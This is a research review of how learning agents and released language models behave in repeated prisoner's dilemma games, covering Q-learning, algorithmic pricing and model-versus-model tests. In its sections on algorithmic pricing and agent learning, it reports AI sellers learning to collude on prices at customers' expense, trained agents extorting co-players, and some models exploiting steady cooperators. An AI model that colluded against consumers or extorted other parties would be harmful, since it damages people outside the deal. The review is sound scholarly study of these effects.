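Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with δ = 0.8 and α = 0.15. Two agents have cooperated for a long time, and one of them estimates that after mutual cooperation, cooperating again is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 and defecting is worth 14.8. It then defects at random while its co-player cooperates, and gets 5. It has rarely been in the state that follows, so its best estimate there, say 15, doesn't yet reflect any retaliation. The new estimate for defecting is

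0.85 × 14.8 + 0.15 × (5 + 0.8 × 15) = 15.13.

The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation is now above 15, so a single profitable defection has changed what the agent will do in that state. If the co-player retaliates, the low payoff reduces a different estimate, the one for the state after the defection. The agent will rate defecting below cooperating only after its best estimate for that later state falls below 12.5 and it then defects on a cooperator again. Against a co-player that always plays tit-for-tat, this will eventually happen, because the later state's true value is 12.

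If T had been 50 instead of 5, the same update would have raised the estimate to 21.9. But the agent has to defect to learn that T is higher. In many studies the exploration rate falls to zero, and a pair that was cooperating by then would continue to cooperate however high T rose, since neither agent would ever receive the new payoff.

### Why simple learners drift towards defection

Q-learners treat their opponents as part of the environment, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2018) point out in *Q-Learning to Cooperate*, a preliminary report. Both agents move at random at first, so defecting earns an average of 3 a round and cooperating 1.5, and neither choice affects the co-player's next move. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, notes that an agent can't learn to cooperate from a rival that moves at random, because such a rival never punishes defection.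 Both agents therefore learn to defect. After that, an agent that cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1, so it soon stops.

In early computer science studies, including one by Sandholm and Crites in 1996, Q-learners rarely cooperated more than 30% of the time. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues described the same tendency towards mutual defection and proposed a remedy called LOLA.

Q-learners don't always end up defecting. With more rounds and more exploration than in the early studies, Calvano and colleagues often got cooperation rates above 90%. In one of their games, grim trigger could support cooperation when δ was at least 1/3, and win-stay lose-shift could when δ was at least 1/2. But the agents only started cooperating when δ reached about 2/3, and cooperation declined again when δ was very high. They almost never learned grim trigger, which earns little while agents are still exploring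 because a single random defection can end cooperation.

### Learners compared with people

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) had Q-learners play games that experimenters use with people. A player got 50 points for defecting on a cooperator, 12 for cooperating with a defector and 25 for mutual defection. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48, which makes g equal to 2.57, 0.67 or 0.09. Combining these three rewards with four values of δ gave twelve games.

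The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of agents for each game. Each agent remembered only the previous round and had a learning rate (α) of 0.15. Exploration faded slowly enough for each table entry to get about 20 random visits. Training ended when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. Each pair then played 1,000 rounds with learning switched off. The human data came from earlier studies and from new experiments with 240 people.

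The table shows how often people cooperated, followed by the figure for Q-learners. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% / 0%* | 21% / 0%* | 45% / 3%* |
| 0.75 | 19% / 0%* | 60% / 0.4%* | 68% / 31%* |
| 0.9 | 36% / 9%* | 80% / 39% | 89% / 66% |
| 0.95 | 52% / 38% | 83% / 55% | 88% / 60%* |

People cooperated more than the learners in all twelve games, and significantly more in eight. The 41-point gap at δ = 0.9 and R = 40 was not significant, probably because the human groups fell between pairs of learners that cooperated almost all the time and pairs that almost never did. Most surprisingly, the learners practically never cooperated at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, even though the belief threshold there is only 0.27.

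The comparison is imperfect because the algorithms' figures come from after training, while the human figures include people's first attempts. Including those attempts probably inflates the human figures in games where people learn to defect.

**Strategies.** When δ was at least 0.9 and R at least 40, between 83% and 95% of people used strategies from the tit-for-tat and grim-trigger families. The learners used some tit-for-tat, but also two strategies that people in these games didn't use: win-stay lose-shift and what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift. Win-shift lose-shift cooperates only after both players have defected, so two agents that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At R = 48, it accounted for 56% of learned strategies when δ was 0.9 and 64% when δ was 0.95.

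This strategy is easy to exploit. At R = 48, two agents using it average 36.5 points a round. An agent that always defected against it would average 37.5, while the agent using it would average 18.5.

Agents can learn this strategy by coincidence. While both are defecting, their estimated value of defecting may fall below that of cooperating, which they have seldom tried. If both switch to cooperating at about the same time, each gets 48 instead of 25, which reinforces the switch. An agent could do better by defecting while the other cooperates, but it may have too little experience of the state that follows to have learned this. The strategy became less common but didn't disappear when agents kept exploring at least 5% of the time.

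More exploration made cooperation rates more extreme. Kasberger and colleagues raised the number of random visits per table entry from 20 to 1,000. At δ = 0.95, cooperation rose from 60% to 91% for R = 48 and from 55% to 85% for R = 40, slightly above the human rates, but fell from 38% to 8% for R = 32.

Win-stay lose-shift became the most common strategy in the games with high δ and R, where its single round of punishment is enough to deter defection. Kasberger and colleagues also describe it as an equilibrium at R = 32 and δ = 0.95, but this appears to be a mistake, because a defector would gain 18 points and lose only 7 in the next round. In that game, 92% of the agents learned to always defect. Even where a cooperative equilibrium exists, thorough exploration doesn't always lead agents to it. At δ = 0.9 and R = 40, win-stay lose-shift deters defection, but more exploration halved cooperation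 to about 20%.

Agents with **reshuffled partners** cooperated less. In the main simulations each agent had one partner throughout, whereas people in the laboratory changed partners. When Kasberger and colleagues reshuffled groups of ten agents after every supergame, cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Win-shift lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. The larger groups also trained for longer, which may explain part of the change. When the same two agents played many separate supergames together, the results were close to those of the main simulations.

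### A frontier for cooperation

In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2022) tried to predict which games lead Q-learners to cooperate. He tested 150,000 combinations of payoffs, δ, learning rates and exploration rates, simulating 100 games of a million rounds for each combination.

His formula starts from an imaginary population of grim-trigger players and unconditional defectors, in which grim trigger spreads only if its share is above the belief threshold p*. Schaefer treats this as a hill with its top at p* and compares how far the ground drops on the cooperative side, E_C, with how far it drops on the other, E_D. His definitions imply that

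E_C/E_D = (1 − p*)³(1 + p*) / (p*³(2 − p*)).

The ratio is 1 when p* is 1/2 and rises as p* falls. In the simulations, cooperative strategies began to appear when the ratio reached

K(α) × ε × δ/(1 − δ),

where K(α) is a correction that Schaefer estimated from the simulations themselves. The frontier is therefore a good summary of what the learners did, and he has no proof that they must behave this way.

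Without the correction for learning and exploration, the frontier at δ = 0.8 is a belief threshold of about 0.37. In the x-game from the theory section, x must therefore be below about 6 for simple learners to cooperate, which is stricter than the limits of 6.7 for risk dominance and 8 for equilibrium. The correction makes the condition even stricter for most of the learning and exploration rates that Schaefer tried.

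The uncorrected frontier also predicts human cooperation fairly well. Schaefer compared it with the experiments Dal Bó and Fréchette collected and found that human and Q-learner cooperation rates had a correlation above 0.8. Kasberger and colleagues found that people cooperate much more than Q-learners overall, but both may still respond to the same differences between games. The frontier fits the human treatment in which only about a third of people cooperated although cooperation was risk dominant, since that game is on the side where the frontier predicts defection.

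Schaefer counted strategies as cooperative only if they could recover from mutual defection, which excludes grim trigger. Most of the cooperative pairs used win-stay lose-shift, alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, or always cooperated. In the games most favourable to cooperation, Always Cooperate tended to displace win-stay lose-shift, so agents in those games were the easiest to exploit.

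### The forced-deviation test

Economists call it collusion when firms cooperate to keep prices above the competitive level at their customers' expense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that Q-learning sellers consistently learned to collude without communicating. In the main simulation, two sellers chose among 15 prices and remembered the last price each had set.

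To find out what kept the sellers from undercutting each other, Calvano and colleagues let a pair finish learning and then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price too, and both gradually returned to their old prices over the next few periods. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness. If they are right, the sellers learned something like the conditional strategies that sustain cooperation in theory.

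Asker, Fershtman and Pakes soon found that simulated sellers also settled on prices well above cost when they had no memory or cared only about the current period, so that punishment could play no part. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied that such collusion is "spurious", meaning that the agents have missed a chance to earn more. They traced it to how the agents explored. Asker and colleagues had set all the initial estimates far too high, so an agent would try an action, earn less than it had estimated and move on to another. When Calvano and colleagues used random exploration instead, sellers without memory almost always settled on the lowest price above cost. Patient sellers with memory still earned more than 80% of monopoly profits and responded to a forced price cut.

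Epivent and Lambin then found that sellers reacted to a forced price increase in the same way as to a cut. A human cartel would have no reason to punish a member for charging more. Calvano and colleagues answered that grim trigger also punishes departures from the agreed price in either direction, but they admitted it was puzzling that agents would learn this by trial and error.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, make the most thorough case against the punishment interpretation. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers and repeated the original test, and the result held up. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and the one-period undercut lost money in 92% of them. They then switched off learning and ran further tests.

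- **Better ways to cheat.** A forced undercut lasts one period, after which the seller goes back to its old strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable strategy against each seller's partner, which might involve undercutting repeatedly. It raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In only one pair were both sellers already playing their best response.
- **An opponent that really punishes.** Against a programmed grim-trigger seller that started out cooperating, 77% of the trained sellers undercut it within four periods and never returned to cooperation.
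- **New partners.** Within the original pairs, prices averaged 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When sellers from different pairs met, this fell to 13%.
- **Untrained sellers.** Pairs with random tables, which had learned nothing, also returned to their earlier prices after a forced change in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs.

The last result has a simple explanation. With two fixed tables and a one-period memory, there are only 225 possible states, so play must eventually repeat. In 89% of the trained pairs, every starting point led to the same cycle, so these sellers would return to their old prices after any disturbance, whether or not anyone had cheated.

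Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the sellers stop exploring before they discover the more profitable ways to cheat. The 17.5% figure comes from a simplified training schedule. For five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original study, the gain was 10.4%.

Tests of more sophisticated learners have not settled the dispute. Frick used soft actor-critic, a method that represents strategies with neural networks and can set any price within a range. In 36% of his tests, a one-period undercut was unprofitable after 50,000 periods of training, which he attributes to learned punishment. But the figure was 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so passing this test is weak evidence that an agent has learned to punish. When undercutting was profitable, it usually raised profit by no more than 1%. Lopes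 de Moraes and De Losso found the large profits in longer deviations, but Frick didn't calculate the gain from the best longer deviation in these tests.

The dispute matters for attempts to break up such collusion. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) accepts the punishment interpretation and proposes to detect and dismantle the retaliation. If there is little real deterrence to remove, it may work better to change the sellers' partners, at least for a while. Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that reshuffled sellers partly restored their high profits if they could keep learning, although this took tens of thousands of periods. (Pricing software in real markets raises the further question of how often firms retrain it.)

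The evidence so far supports a limited version of the punishment claim. The sellers' responses make the simplest form of cheating unprofitable, but a co-player that could work out their strategies and plan ahead would often have good reason to cheat.

### Anticipating the co-player's learning

Q-learners ignore the fact that their co-players are learning too. Foerster and colleagues designed LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, to take this into account. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy θ₁ to raise its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the co-player's strategy θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise

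V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the co-player is about to make to raise its own payoff. This change depends on θ₁, so the agent can try to influence it. For example, if the agent cooperates only with cooperators, the co-player's next update is likely to make it more cooperative. An ordinary learner ignores that benefit, while a LOLA agent includes it in the calculation.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) point out that methods of this kind, including the later Advantage Alignment, must assume a particular learning rule for the co-player. This assumption is inconsistent if the co-player also anticipates the agent's learning. Other methods avoid this by dividing agents into fast learners and slower ones that watch the fast learners change. Weis and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could learn to cooperate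 without assuming a learning rule or dividing agents into fast and slow learners.

The agents were sequence models, neural networks that read the whole game so far before each move. Such a model can adapt to a co-player during a game without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agents played half of their 100-round games against another learning agent and half against simple programs, whose probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round were chosen at random. The agents were not told which kind of co-player they had. Under these conditions, learning agents trained with either of two methods came to cooperate with each other.

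Weis and colleagues then recreated the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against the varied simple programs. Because different programs required different responses, the agent learned to identify its opponent and settle on the best response to it within a single game.

They next froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which kept cooperating while the new agent took the larger share. The frozen agent was vulnerable because it adapted to whatever brought it the most reward, like the self-interested co-players in Press and Dyson's simulations.

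Finally, two extortionate agents played each other and continued learning. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during the game, weight updates then reinforced the change, and the agents ended up cooperating.

Two further experiments support this account. In one, agents trained only against another learner, so they had no need to become adaptable. In the other, agents met varied co-players but knew from the start which program or kind of agent they faced. The agents ended up defecting in both experiments. To learn to cooperate, they therefore needed varied co-players and also had to work out during the game whom they were playing.

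The staged experiments show that adaptation can lead to extortion and then to cooperation, but in the full training these steps happen at once, so it is harder to be sure that they are responsible for the cooperation. The games also had a fixed length of 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues treat as an approximation to an endless game because their networks are small. A more capable agent might learn to count the rounds and defect near the end. And since the cooperation arose because agents were vulnerable to extortion, an agent that kept adapting after training might be open to extortion by a new co-player, as the frozen agent was.

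### What the small games leave out

These learners need far more experience than a business partner would tolerate. If prices changed every hour, the million or so periods that Q-learning sellers need would take 114 years, and Frick's 50,000 periods would take about six years.

The results also depend on how simple the game is. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave sellers 200 possible prices instead of 15 but no extra training, average prices fell from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly level. With the same amount of training, each agent in a larger game experiences a smaller share of the possible situations. In most of these simulations, agents also observe every past move correctly, so they never have to decide whether a bad outcome was an accident or a defection.

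Kasberger et al. and Schaefer trained new pairs of agents for each set of payoffs. Their results show where cooperation appears, but not when an established pair would abandon it. A Q-learner also can't respond to news that its table doesn't represent. If two Q-learners had learned to swap crates of good parts, both would still ship good parts in the final week after a notice that one company was closing on Friday.

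## Tests of language models as released

A language model, unlike a Q-learner, can read a notice that a trading partner will close on Friday. Researchers can therefore change its incentives by editing a sentence in the prompt, then compare its moves before and after. The studies below tested released models without further training.

### Working out a strategy one move at a time

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, mostly asked models for single moves instead of having them play whole games. In the prompt, they labelled the two options L and R, gave the payoffs as 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, and mentioned "several rounds". They then either said it was the first round or gave the outcome of the previous one, and asked for the next move. They tested each model 50 times in each of the five resulting situations. The table shows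 how often the models cooperated, with the model's own last move first in the column headings.

| Model | First round | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | Win-stay lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Grim trigger |
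| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | Generous tit-for-tat |

Forgiver defects only after the co-player has exploited it, and then cooperates again, whatever the co-player did in the meantime. Against Always Defect, it alternates between being exploited and defecting, as win-stay lose-shift does.

Because each model's answers specify a complete strategy, Pal and colleagues could calculate how that strategy would do against any opponent. In an endless game, no opponent could profit by exploiting any of the five models. In a game with an expected 100 rounds, this was true only of GPT-4o and Llama. An opponent that always defected against Claude in such a game would expect to gain only one point, scoring 301 instead of 300, but Claude's total would fall from 300 to about 50.

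These percentages are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the models' output nearly deterministic. The 50 identical answers may be little more than one answer repeated, and a slightly different prompt might change all of them.

### A shorter game

To vary δ, Pal and colleagues added a sentence giving the probability that the game would end after each round. In a separate test, they described a single round with no further interaction. The table shows first-round cooperation next to the belief threshold p*. Three of Gemini's entries are ranges because the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures.

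| Chance of ending | δ | p* | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.005 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.06 | 100% | 74–90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.14 | 100% | 50–60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 20–46% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| One round only | 0 | none | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the first three rows, opening with cooperation makes sense for any player that isn't very pessimistic. At δ = 0.5, even a player certain that its co-player used grim trigger would earn only as much by cooperating as by defecting. Four of the five models still cooperated almost every time. Three of those four always defected in the one-round game, so they respond to whether the game can continue, but their first moves hardly depend on how long it is likely to last.

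The prompt's wording may partly explain this result. The prompt still mentioned "several rounds" when the game had a 50% chance of ending after the first, so a model might reasonably have expected a longer game than the probability implied.

The models' replies to defection changed more than their opening moves. When the chance of the game ending rose from 1% to 50%, GPT-5's cooperation fell from 86% to 18% after it had exploited the co-player, and from 100% to 64% after mutual defection. Claude's replies didn't change, which made it easier to exploit as that chance rose. Pal and colleagues compared each model's strategy with a million randomly generated opponents that remember one round. At a 1% chance of ending, 2% of these opponents earned more against Claude than Claude earned against a copy of itself. That share rose to 22% at a 10% chance, 50% at 20% and 100% at 50%.

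Llama used grim trigger or something very close to it throughout, and Pal and colleagues classified it as a partner at every δ they tested. This result is partly luck, because the lowest δ they tested was 0.5, which is also the lowest at which grim trigger deters defection with these payoffs. Llama also cooperated all 50 times in the one-round game, so its use of grim trigger probably wasn't based on a calculation that the game was long enough for the strategy to work.

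Somewhat newer models also seem insensitive to δ. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play repeated games and found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma didn't depend on whether δ was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. With the payoffs used, 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperation is risk dominant at all three values, so a model that cooperated whenever this was true would behave the same at each. People do respond to differences in this range, though. The belief threshold rises from 0.11 at δ = 0.9 to 0.43 at δ = 0.7, which by Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimate for experienced players would lower first-round cooperation by about 35 percentage points.

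### A larger temptation

Pal and colleagues also tested the x-game from the theory section, in which mutual cooperation pays 10 and defecting always adds x to a player's own payoff. Each cell below shows cooperation in the first round, then cooperation after mutual defection.

| x | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 92% / 72% | 100% / 94% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 96% |
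| 3 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 24% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 96% | 100% / 100% |
| 5 | 100% / 100% | 80% / 2% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 74% | 100% / 86% |
| 9 | 100% / 100% | 10% / 0% | 96% / 0% | 96% / 48% | 100% / 38% |
| 10 | 100% / 0% | 28% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 16% / 0% | 100% / 26% |

The prompt again mentioned "several rounds" without giving δ, so theory doesn't predict the exact value of x at which the models should stop cooperating. If a model expected ten rounds, the critical value would be x = 9, where cooperating is worthwhile only for a player who is certain of its co-player's cooperation. GPT-5's opening moves fit this fairly well. It opened with cooperation up to x = 9 and mostly stopped doing so at x = 10, where mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection. Gemini became cautious at much lower values of x. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama always opened with cooperation, even at x = 10.

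Claude used the same strategy, Forgiver, from x = 0 to x = 9, but when x is above 5, a player earns more by always defecting against Forgiver than by cooperating with it. The defector earns 10 + x and x in alternate rounds, an average of 5 + x, while mutual cooperation earns 10. At x = 9, the defector would average 14 and Claude 4.5, half of what Claude would get by always defecting too.

Llama adjusted its replies as x changed, but erratically. It forgave 26% of defections at x = 2, 60% at x = 3, 10% at x = 5 and 34% at x = 9. For generous tit-for-tat in a long game, the highest safe rate of forgiveness is 1 − x/10, or 10% at x = 9. Llama only roughly follows that strategy, but the limit is a good guide to when opponents can exploit it. At x = 7, 8 and 9, more than 90% of the random opponents earned more against Llama than Llama earns against a copy of itself.

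GPT-4o's simpler response worked better. It became less likely to restart cooperation as x rose, and by x = 5 it used grim trigger, which deters defection in a long enough game at any x below 10.

### Larger numbers, same incentives

Unlike raising x, multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the incentive to defect. The five models Han and colleagues tested responded to this scaling anyway, some much more than others.

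Grok 4.20 cooperated between 27% and 91% of the time, depending on the scale, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37% and 45%. The largest changes came at scales below the original, and raising the scale above it had no consistent effect. Some models became more cooperative as the scale increased and others less, so an average across models would hide much of the effect.

This means a company's choice of units could matter. An agent might behave differently if its instructions gave the weekly profit as $3,000 rather than as 0.003 million dollars. Tests of temptation are also harder to interpret, because raising T also puts a larger number in the prompt, and a model could be reacting to the number itself.

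Han and colleagues also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen3 and Grok did so at every scale, while Claude and Gemini cooperated more at larger scales when told they were cooperative. The "selfish" agents may have cooperated more partly because the prompt described a criminal interrogation, where a cooperative suspect could be one who helps the police. Han and colleagues did not test this explanation.

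In all five models, an agent's own previous move predicted its next move better than the co-player's previous move did. This looks more like habit than reciprocity. However, the analysis combined agents with different instructions, and a mixture of steady cooperators and steady defectors would produce the same pattern even if none acted from habit.

### A last round that both players can see

Pal and colleagues also had the models play whole games against each other and against copies of themselves, one game for each of the 15 pairings. When the models were told the game would last at least ten rounds, they all cooperated in every round. When they were told it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round.

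Defecting in the last round earns more whatever the co-player does, so the other four models missed a gain of at least one point. GPT-5 defected in that round and earned 32 points instead of 30 against the other models. It did not follow the unravelling argument a step further and defect in round nine against another GPT-5. People with experience of such games defect a little early, but each pair of models played only once and could not learn from earlier games.

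Pal and colleagues cite *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025) as finding that GPT-4, an older model, defected in every round once the prompt gave a probability of the game ending, even a very small one. GPT-4o did not do this in Pal and colleagues' test. Results from one generation of models may therefore not apply to the next, even when both come from the same company.

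In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether cooperation unravels as models gain experience. They put five copies of a model in a group, and every pair played a game of exactly ten rounds. The group then played again, with each agent seeing anonymous records of earlier games. Among people, the first defection tends to come earlier with practice. Cooperation among the models often broke down in other ways, such as random early defections or switching back and forth between cooperating and defecting, so the timing of the first defection was a poor measure of unravelling.

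In some groups, two of the five agents had instructions to keep cooperating and to forgive occasional defections. Their presence raised the other agents' cooperation by 14 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 12 for a DeepSeek model, but lowered it by 9 for Gemma 3 and about 12 for Llama 3.1. Steady cooperators can help sustain cooperation among people, but these results suggest that some models exploit them. All five models were small, with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

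### What the prompt asks for

Adding one sentence to the prompt could change the models' behaviour more than large changes in the payoffs did. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to the original prompt, Claude and GPT-4o went from always cooperating in the first round to never doing so. Gemini also stopped cooperating, while GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated every time.

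The instruction was bad for the models that followed it most literally. Pal and colleagues calculated what the five resulting strategies would score against each other and against copies of themselves in games lasting 100 rounds on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o would average 1.36 points a round, GPT-5 1.54 and Llama 1.79. Without the instruction, all five would have averaged at least 2.9.

Showing a model more of the game's history can also change its strategy. With one round of history, Claude punished a defection for one round. With two, it punished a constant defector for two rounds before trying to cooperate again. This lowers the defector's average payoff from 3 to 2.33, which makes constant defection unprofitable in a long game. A deployed agent would probably see much more than two rounds, so its strategy could differ again.

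The models may also recognise the game. Pal and colleagues avoided the usual names, but the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the ones Axelrod used in his tournaments, which are often discussed in the kind of text that models learn from. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that something similar may explain why their models did better in the prisoner's dilemma than in less familiar games. Good play in a famous game is therefore weak evidence that a model would work out the incentives in a business contract.

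### Changing the rules

Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules of the game as well as the payoffs. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They instructed every model to maximise its own points.

The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In a public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a shared fund. In a trust game, one player can invest with another, who may keep the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, and the one who names the lower price gets a bonus.

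Without any added rules, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time. Some of this cooperation came from confused reasoning. GPT-4o sometimes identified one action as always better but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player:

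- **Repetition.** Players keep the same co-player, with δ at 0.8, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players get a new co-player every round and see that player's recent record. In one version, they also see the records of that player's past co-players.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose for them. For example, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting.
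- **Contracts.** Players can agree to payments that depend on their actions. If a defector has to pay a cooperator 2 points in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 2 whatever the co-player does, and defecting earns 1.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows average earnings across the four games, on a scale where 0% is what each player earns if all defect and 100% is what each earns if all cooperate. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common.

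| Added rule | Average earnings | Earnings after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, co-player's record only | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier co-players' records | 23% | not tested |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

This is good evidence that these models respond to large changes in incentives. Most of them defect when defecting clearly gives them a higher payoff, and the same models cooperate much more when the rules give them a reason to. In their written reasoning, they also mention their own payoff more often than fairness or trust. An agent like this would probably stop cooperating if it noticed that the reason had disappeared.

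Repetition was much less effective when co-players changed. Players then had to rely on each other's records, which the models used badly. The models sensibly defected 80–100% of the time against players who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with players who had just cooperated than with players who had no record, so cooperating was not rewarded. With reputation, a lower δ was associated with more cooperation, the opposite of what theory predicts.

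In the selection simulation, models that earned more replaced those that earned less, but no model learned anything. When the games were repeated, the models that earned more were those that cooperated successfully with each other. A company choosing among released models might produce this kind of selection, but only if it could see how much each model earned.

Contracts also made some models exploitable. Claude averaged 56% under contracts, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. But Claude's average varied a lot from game to game, and the problem mostly disappeared after selection removed the models that sometimes defected.

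### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Tewolde and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 in which models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering cooperated less than other models: *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed in language models* by Li and Shirado, and *Corrupted by reasoning* by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. *Corrupted by reasoning* found that these models tended to free-ride in public goods games.

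Jung and colleagues found a possible cause in one case where Qwen3-8B defected. The model assigned its co-player a probability p of cooperating and calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1. The arithmetic is correct for a single round, but the game had 30, and the model, like Q-learners, left out the effect of its move on the co-player's later moves.

Qwen3-8B distinguished better between generous and extortionate opponents when given a one-sentence reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score. Its cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher against generous opponents than against extortionate ones without the reminder, and 80 points higher with it. Most of the improvement came from steadier cooperation with generous opponents. The reminder barely affected Llama 3.1, which doesn't produce long reasoning. Jung and colleagues tried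 the reminder on only these two models, and it nearly gives away the answer.

They regard it as a sign of healthy reciprocity when a model cooperates much more with generous opponents than with extortionate ones. But their extortioners were programs with fixed probabilities, and the best reply to those is to cooperate. Against the harsher one, always cooperating earns about 1.9 points a round in the long run, while always defecting earns 1. The reasoning models often ended up near mutual defection with these opponents, so they gave up points to punish programs that could not learn from it. Llama 3.1 looks gullible because it cooperated slightly more with extortioners than with generous players, but cooperating with extortioners was the more profitable choice.

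Other evidence suggests that models don't need long reasoning to defect. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-round games, Qwen3 and the version of Gemini without reasoning defected just as consistently as the reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o always defected in Pal and colleagues' one-round game, even though the prompt asked for a single letter with no explanation.

The cleanest comparison is for Gemini 3 Flash, which Tewolde and colleagues ran with and without reasoning. Under repetition, it earned 63% with reasoning and 65% without. Under mediation, it earned 87% with reasoning and 85% without. Earnings don't directly measure how often the model cooperated, but these give no sign that reasoning made cooperation collapse.

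Comparisons between models are harder to interpret because the models also differ in size, training and age. In Pal and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 reasoned at length and was more forgiving than GPT-4o. In Jung and colleagues' one-round games without information about the co-player, reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and other models 20% of the time, but each model had only ten trials.

The evidence suggests that whether a model that reasons more will cooperate less depends on the game and on how far ahead the model looks. Reasoning can lead a model to defect when defecting pays, or when the model considers only the current round. It can also help a model see why cooperating is worthwhile in a longer game.

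### Populations and shared resources

A company might ask a model to write a trading strategy once and then run it many times. Willis and colleagues studied this kind of use in *Will systems of LLM agents cooperate* (2025), which Pal and colleagues summarise. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were asked to write aggressive, neutral and cooperative strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turn them into computer programs. The programs competed in a simulated population, where those that earned more were more likely to be copied, until one attitude had taken over.

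Aggressive strategies rarely won. They did better when the prompt used the language of game theory, especially if GPT-4o had written them. The risk was greatest when aggression was the best response to other aggressive strategies. Random mistakes led Claude's strategies into mutual defection more often. Neutral and cooperative prompts produced similar behaviour, so the models may lean towards cooperation by default or may not distinguish well between the two attitudes. Both models are old, and newer ones might write more effective aggressive strategies.

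In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues studied groups that share a resource, such as a lake full of fish. In their simulation, GovSim, each agent decides how much to take, the agents talk, and what remains grows back. If they take too much, the stock collapses. Most models of the time exhausted the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer whose only goal was its own catch to a group that had been managing its resource well, the group became more likely to fail.

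Tewolde and colleagues' public goods game poses a problem similar to GovSim's on a smaller scale. Most of the newer models they tested contributed almost nothing when playing it once without added rules. The newer models might do much better in GovSim, where agents can talk and will meet again.

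## Training experiments with language models

Released language models often cooperate in a game even though nobody has rewarded them for cooperating in it. In a training experiment, researchers reward a model for the points it earns, adjust its weights to make higher-scoring moves more likely, and check how much of the cooperation remains. They can also compare different rewards to see which leave the model open to exploitation.

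### Three games

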